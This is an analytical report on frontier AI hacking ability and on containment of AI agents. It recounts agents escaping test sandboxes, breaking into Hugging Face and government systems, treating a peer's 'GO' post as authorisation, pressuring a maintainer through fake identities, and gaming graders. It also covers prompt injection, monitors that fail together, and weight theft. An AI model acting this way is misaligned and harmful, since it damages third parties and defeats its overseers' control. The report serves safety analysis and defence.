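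Progress in 2026 was fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's easier simulation, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was weakly defended, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said at the time that models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more weaknesses (Clarke, *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*). In Zero Energy, by contrast, the Astra models devised new techniques and built their own tools when existing ones failed.

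Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws in real software, but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Yet OpenAI placed the same model at its Critical level for cyberattacks. To reach that level, a model must produce, without a person guiding each step, either working exploits for many hardened real-world systems or new attack strategies against hardened targets. The two assessments may not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and comparing them requires knowing which protections were running.

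These results don't show that a model could steal another model's weights, which would require getting into a much larger network with staff watching it and moving terabytes of data out unnoticed. But they make it less certain that the measures RAND lists under each security level are enough to meet it. A company meets SL3 if it can stop a criminal gang, and a gang with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra is a stronger opponent than the gangs RAND's experts had in mind in 2024, so a company could drop a level without changing its defenses.

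Safeguards on OpenAI's models will delay this only until similar open-weight models exist. Haigh expects them in 2027, because open-weight models have recently been four to six months behind. AISI warned earlier in the year that such gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability, so his date is uncertain.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models. Two British government pilots have used leading AI models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro. AISI has used such models to check its own research platform for incorrect settings. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave large technology companies early access to Mythos so they could fix their products before attackers had anything similar (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*).

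Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can give the model their source code and full access to their network, and they don't have to hide. But finding a flaw helps them only if they fix it on every machine, because an attacker needs just one they missed. RAND describes how the break-in at LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Rescorla thinks the balance currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

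The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. It also envisages AI agents that search for weaknesses and others that respond to attacks as they happen. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to all the findings. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, another security company, warned that in a hospital a wrong automatic response could be as disruptive as the attack. The figure of 1,000 vulnerabilities doesn't resolve either concern, because it doesn't show how many remained or how long the repairs took.

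AI developers are better placed than hospitals to defend their systems because they have skilled engineers, fairly new systems and early access to the strongest models, and they can update their own servers without waiting for customers. Their weakest points are likely to be suppliers, contractors and employees, where better software helps less. A version of Zero Energy with an AI defender on the network would show whether the models are as good at defending a network as they are at attacking it.

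## What the evidence implies for containment

Containment means keeping a model, its weights and its actions within the limits its operator has set. These limits usually include a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment from which a program should not be able to reach other systems. The attacks described so far suggest four ways for containment to fail:

- An outsider who gets text in front of a contained model may redirect it.
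- Related models used as separate barriers may all miss the same attack.
- A model that is good at breaking into computers may break out of its sandbox.
- Once a thief has copied the weights, none of the operator's limits apply to the copy.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking exercises, in an environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running an unreleased research model broke out of this environment by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They shared discoveries on a message board they had set up without permission, and looked for answers to their exercises on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained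 some private data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests, and its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover them. An alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The company quarantined the model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and began building stricter isolation.

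Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warning signs. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet in late May. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their analysis can't confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks.

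Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. Anthropic disclosed these cases in July. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth in September.

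Also in September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) adds that an agent wrote files to an internal government server and that Australia is conducting a forensic investigation. Albanese's confirmation doesn't show whether the agent broke through its isolation or found it already open.

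AISI had its own incident, described in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' anti-hacking classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped everything within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

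Of these cases, only the one at Hugging Face clearly shows models defeating isolation that engineers had tested. Anthropic's cases mainly show that somebody set up a test environment badly, which is an old problem with ordinary fixes. In AISI's case there was no barrier to the internet. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* notes that the boundaries in the instructions differed from those the technology enforced.

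There are probably many more cases. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' break-ins and cited at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces the same risks. The two counts differ so much that they must be based on different definitions of an incident, and neither measures how often a model defeated working isolation.

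### Text that redirects a contained model

An attacker who can't get into a sandbox may still be able to write something that the model inside will read. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this on ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI's experts found two ordinary software flaws but at first thought them useless because of the product's other protections. When they added an attack that hijacked the agent, they could exploit the flaws about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This could have let an attacker control the systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

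The Hugging Face incident is a different kind of evidence because the agents redirected one another. One agent reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. No outsider was involved, but an outsider able to post on the board might have had the same effect.

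Training can make AI systems harder to redirect. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But such training may have side effects. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects training against prompt injection may have caused this, but isn't sure.

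A stronger defence is to limit what a redirected model can do. If the bookshop's assistant has no connection to the payment system, no web page can make it issue a refund. Network isolation and restricted permissions work this way, as do designs such as CaMeL that control where data can go. None requires the model to recognise an attack. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter limits of this kind for its work on Astra and paused any internal work that did not yet meet them. Such limits make the model less useful, and they can fail if the software that enforces them has flaws.

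### Barriers that share a weakness

If three models each check every request and each misses 10% of attacks, 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) when they fail independently, but 1 in 10 does when they all miss the same attacks.

To estimate the cases between these extremes, let t be the chance that an attack that beats one model also beats the next. The share of attacks that get through is 0.1 × t × t. The last column of the table shows how many different attacks an attacker would have to try for an even chance of success.

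| Chance of also beating the next model (t) | Attacks that pass all three | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1 in 1,000 | About 690 |
| 33% | 1 in 90 | About 60 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 | About 27 |
| 100% (identical failures) | 1 in 10 | About 7 |

The figures in the middle rows are probably too optimistic, because an attack that has beaten two of the models is likely a good one and may have a better chance against the third.

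Models with identical weights belong near the bottom of the table. The middle rows match Tan and colleagues' experiments, where roughly a third to a half of simple suffix attacks carried over from two Llama 2 base models to their fine-tuned versions, and a stronger attack carried over more often. At the other extreme, Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, although few attacks worked on the larger one in any case. A new version of a model could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how much its developer changed and whether the changes blocked known attacks.

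Low transfer can also hide a shared weakness. The attack that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games won only about 3% against two others, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, when the researchers used it unchanged. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that a Go player on the research team adapted the strategy within a few games and then often beat Leela Zero. Low transfer may therefore make systems look like much better separate barriers than they are against an attacker who can learn from each one's responses.

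Most of these experiments measured whether a chat model or a Go program failed, not whether a monitor missed the failure. The most useful missing figure is how often one adaptive attack gets past a leading company's model, its classifiers and its monitor of the model's reasoning. Anthropic compared the errors of two of its layers only on old jailbreaks, and STACK attacked a research system. AISI has begun testing companies' internal monitors, so it may be able to measure that rate.

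Operators can make barriers less likely to fail together by using different kinds. In AISI's incident, software that monitored network traffic raised the alarm and a person refused the malicious code. Neither works like a language model, so there is no particular reason to expect a trick that fools the model to fool them too. People have their own weaknesses, however, which the agent had tried to exploit with fake identities. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

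### A skilled model in a sandbox

A sandbox is made of software, so it probably has flaws that its builders don't know about. Newer models are much better at finding such flaws. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the program that runs website code in the Chrome browser. While exploiting them, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Help Net Security reported that both Astra models also solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation, though under conditions that favoured them.

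A sandbox can reveal information to an agent even if the agent never escapes. In April 2026, AISI put the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Detecting attacks and repairing flaws can be hard when agents are persistent, as OpenAI's experience shows. By 8 July, its staff had revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service they had abused. The agents regained internet access by another route the same day, and the Hugging Face break-in followed. The repairs were still worth making, but OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing.

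Detection looks more promising. OpenAI says that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test after improving its monitoring with lessons from the incident, so a new kind of attack might be harder to catch. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Much of the danger therefore came from testing the model without its usual protections. Testers do this to measure a model's full abilities, so these tests need the strongest isolation.

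The choice of task also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An operator could remove impossible exercises or reward agents for giving up on them. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases.

### The Astra simulation

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built simulated hacking tests at AISI to find out how often models overstep their limits. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that the target uses. In each scenario, earlier attempts at the task had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers and people involved, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers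 ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, with OpenAI's anti-hacking classifiers switched off.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, although the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. They counted an attack as complete if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it. Some runs ended before the model could get that far, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

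Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. That rate, about 8%, would still be unacceptable if the targets were real.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply, a standard message in AISI's testing software, telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval. An operator who wants agents to ask before acting therefore needs either a person to answer or an automatic reply that refuses permission.

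The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke attacks, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. Astra may also have realised that it was in a simulation, where an attack would harm nobody. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning.

OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be right, because a model may break fewer rules in routine work but go further when a hard task seems to leave no other way to succeed. Astra's greater skill may also explain part of its higher score in AISI's test, since a less capable model could start the same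 attack and fail to complete it.

AISI concluded from its own incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". According to Help Net Security, AISI has also warned that sandboxes and monitors could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

### When someone steals the weights

Running a stolen model frees the copy from every limit its operator set, and the theft could also weaken containment of the original. The thief can develop white-box attacks on the copy and use them against the operator's system, which has the same weights. Some of those attacks may also work on the operator's monitor if it is closely related to the stolen model.

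Someone who steals a model can train away its refusals, so developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and found that it worked, but might not last if somebody fine-tunes the model. A thief still needs suitable hardware, and the stolen model will become outdated, but neither gives the owner back control of it.

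RAND's security levels for weights mostly concern human thieves. The July incident shows that operators also have to protect weights from the models they are testing. Hindustan Times quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI says more narrowly that an agent gained administrator access to a research cluster that ran virtual machines, and that the incident did not affect customer data. It doesn't report any theft of weights. But an agent with that much access is a serious threat to any weights it can reach, so operators should keep weights on systems that the test machines can't connect to.

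### FAR.AI's 2023 argument

Many plans for making advanced AI safe use some models to train or check others. For example, one model may score another's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 2023, FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that such plans will fail if the main model can exploit flaws in the models that train or check it. Isolating the system from the internet would keep out human attackers but wouldn't solve this problem, because those models still have to examine the main model's work.

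FAR.AI considered the danger greatest when the helper's scores guide training, because training then favours any behaviour that earns a high score, including cheating. It considered the danger lower when the helper is used for a single final check that the main model knows little about. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved as long as nobody could practically exploit an AI system to cause a catastrophe.

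The prediction about training has held up well. OpenAI found that training had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software copied the original and received a high score. This supports the general worry about flawed scoring, though the flaw was in the testing software, not in a helper model.

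Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face, partly because public descriptions of ExploitGym led them to believe that its final check also required the intended method. OpenAI's version of the check had no such requirement, so their efforts didn't raise their scores. As FAR.AI had expected, the agents' limited knowledge of the check made it hard to exploit, but this did not prevent the damage they did while trying.

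FAR.AI claimed that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system of the time. That claim is harder to apply to the best systems of 2026. Experts still break them, but Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, now says this takes on the order of weeks. Helper models have also proved useful despite their flaws. When OpenAI tested its monitors afterwards, they flagged much of the agents' behaviour.

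The 2023 paper described safety methods that tolerate flawed models as more promising than making every model robust. Restricted permissions and stricter isolation follow the same approach. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for how it completes a task as well as for the result. If those graders are also models, OpenAI is using the arrangement FAR.AI considered most open to exploitation, because the main model could learn to satisfy them without following the rules. OpenAI could test for this by keeping some monitors out of training and checking whether they still agree with the graders.
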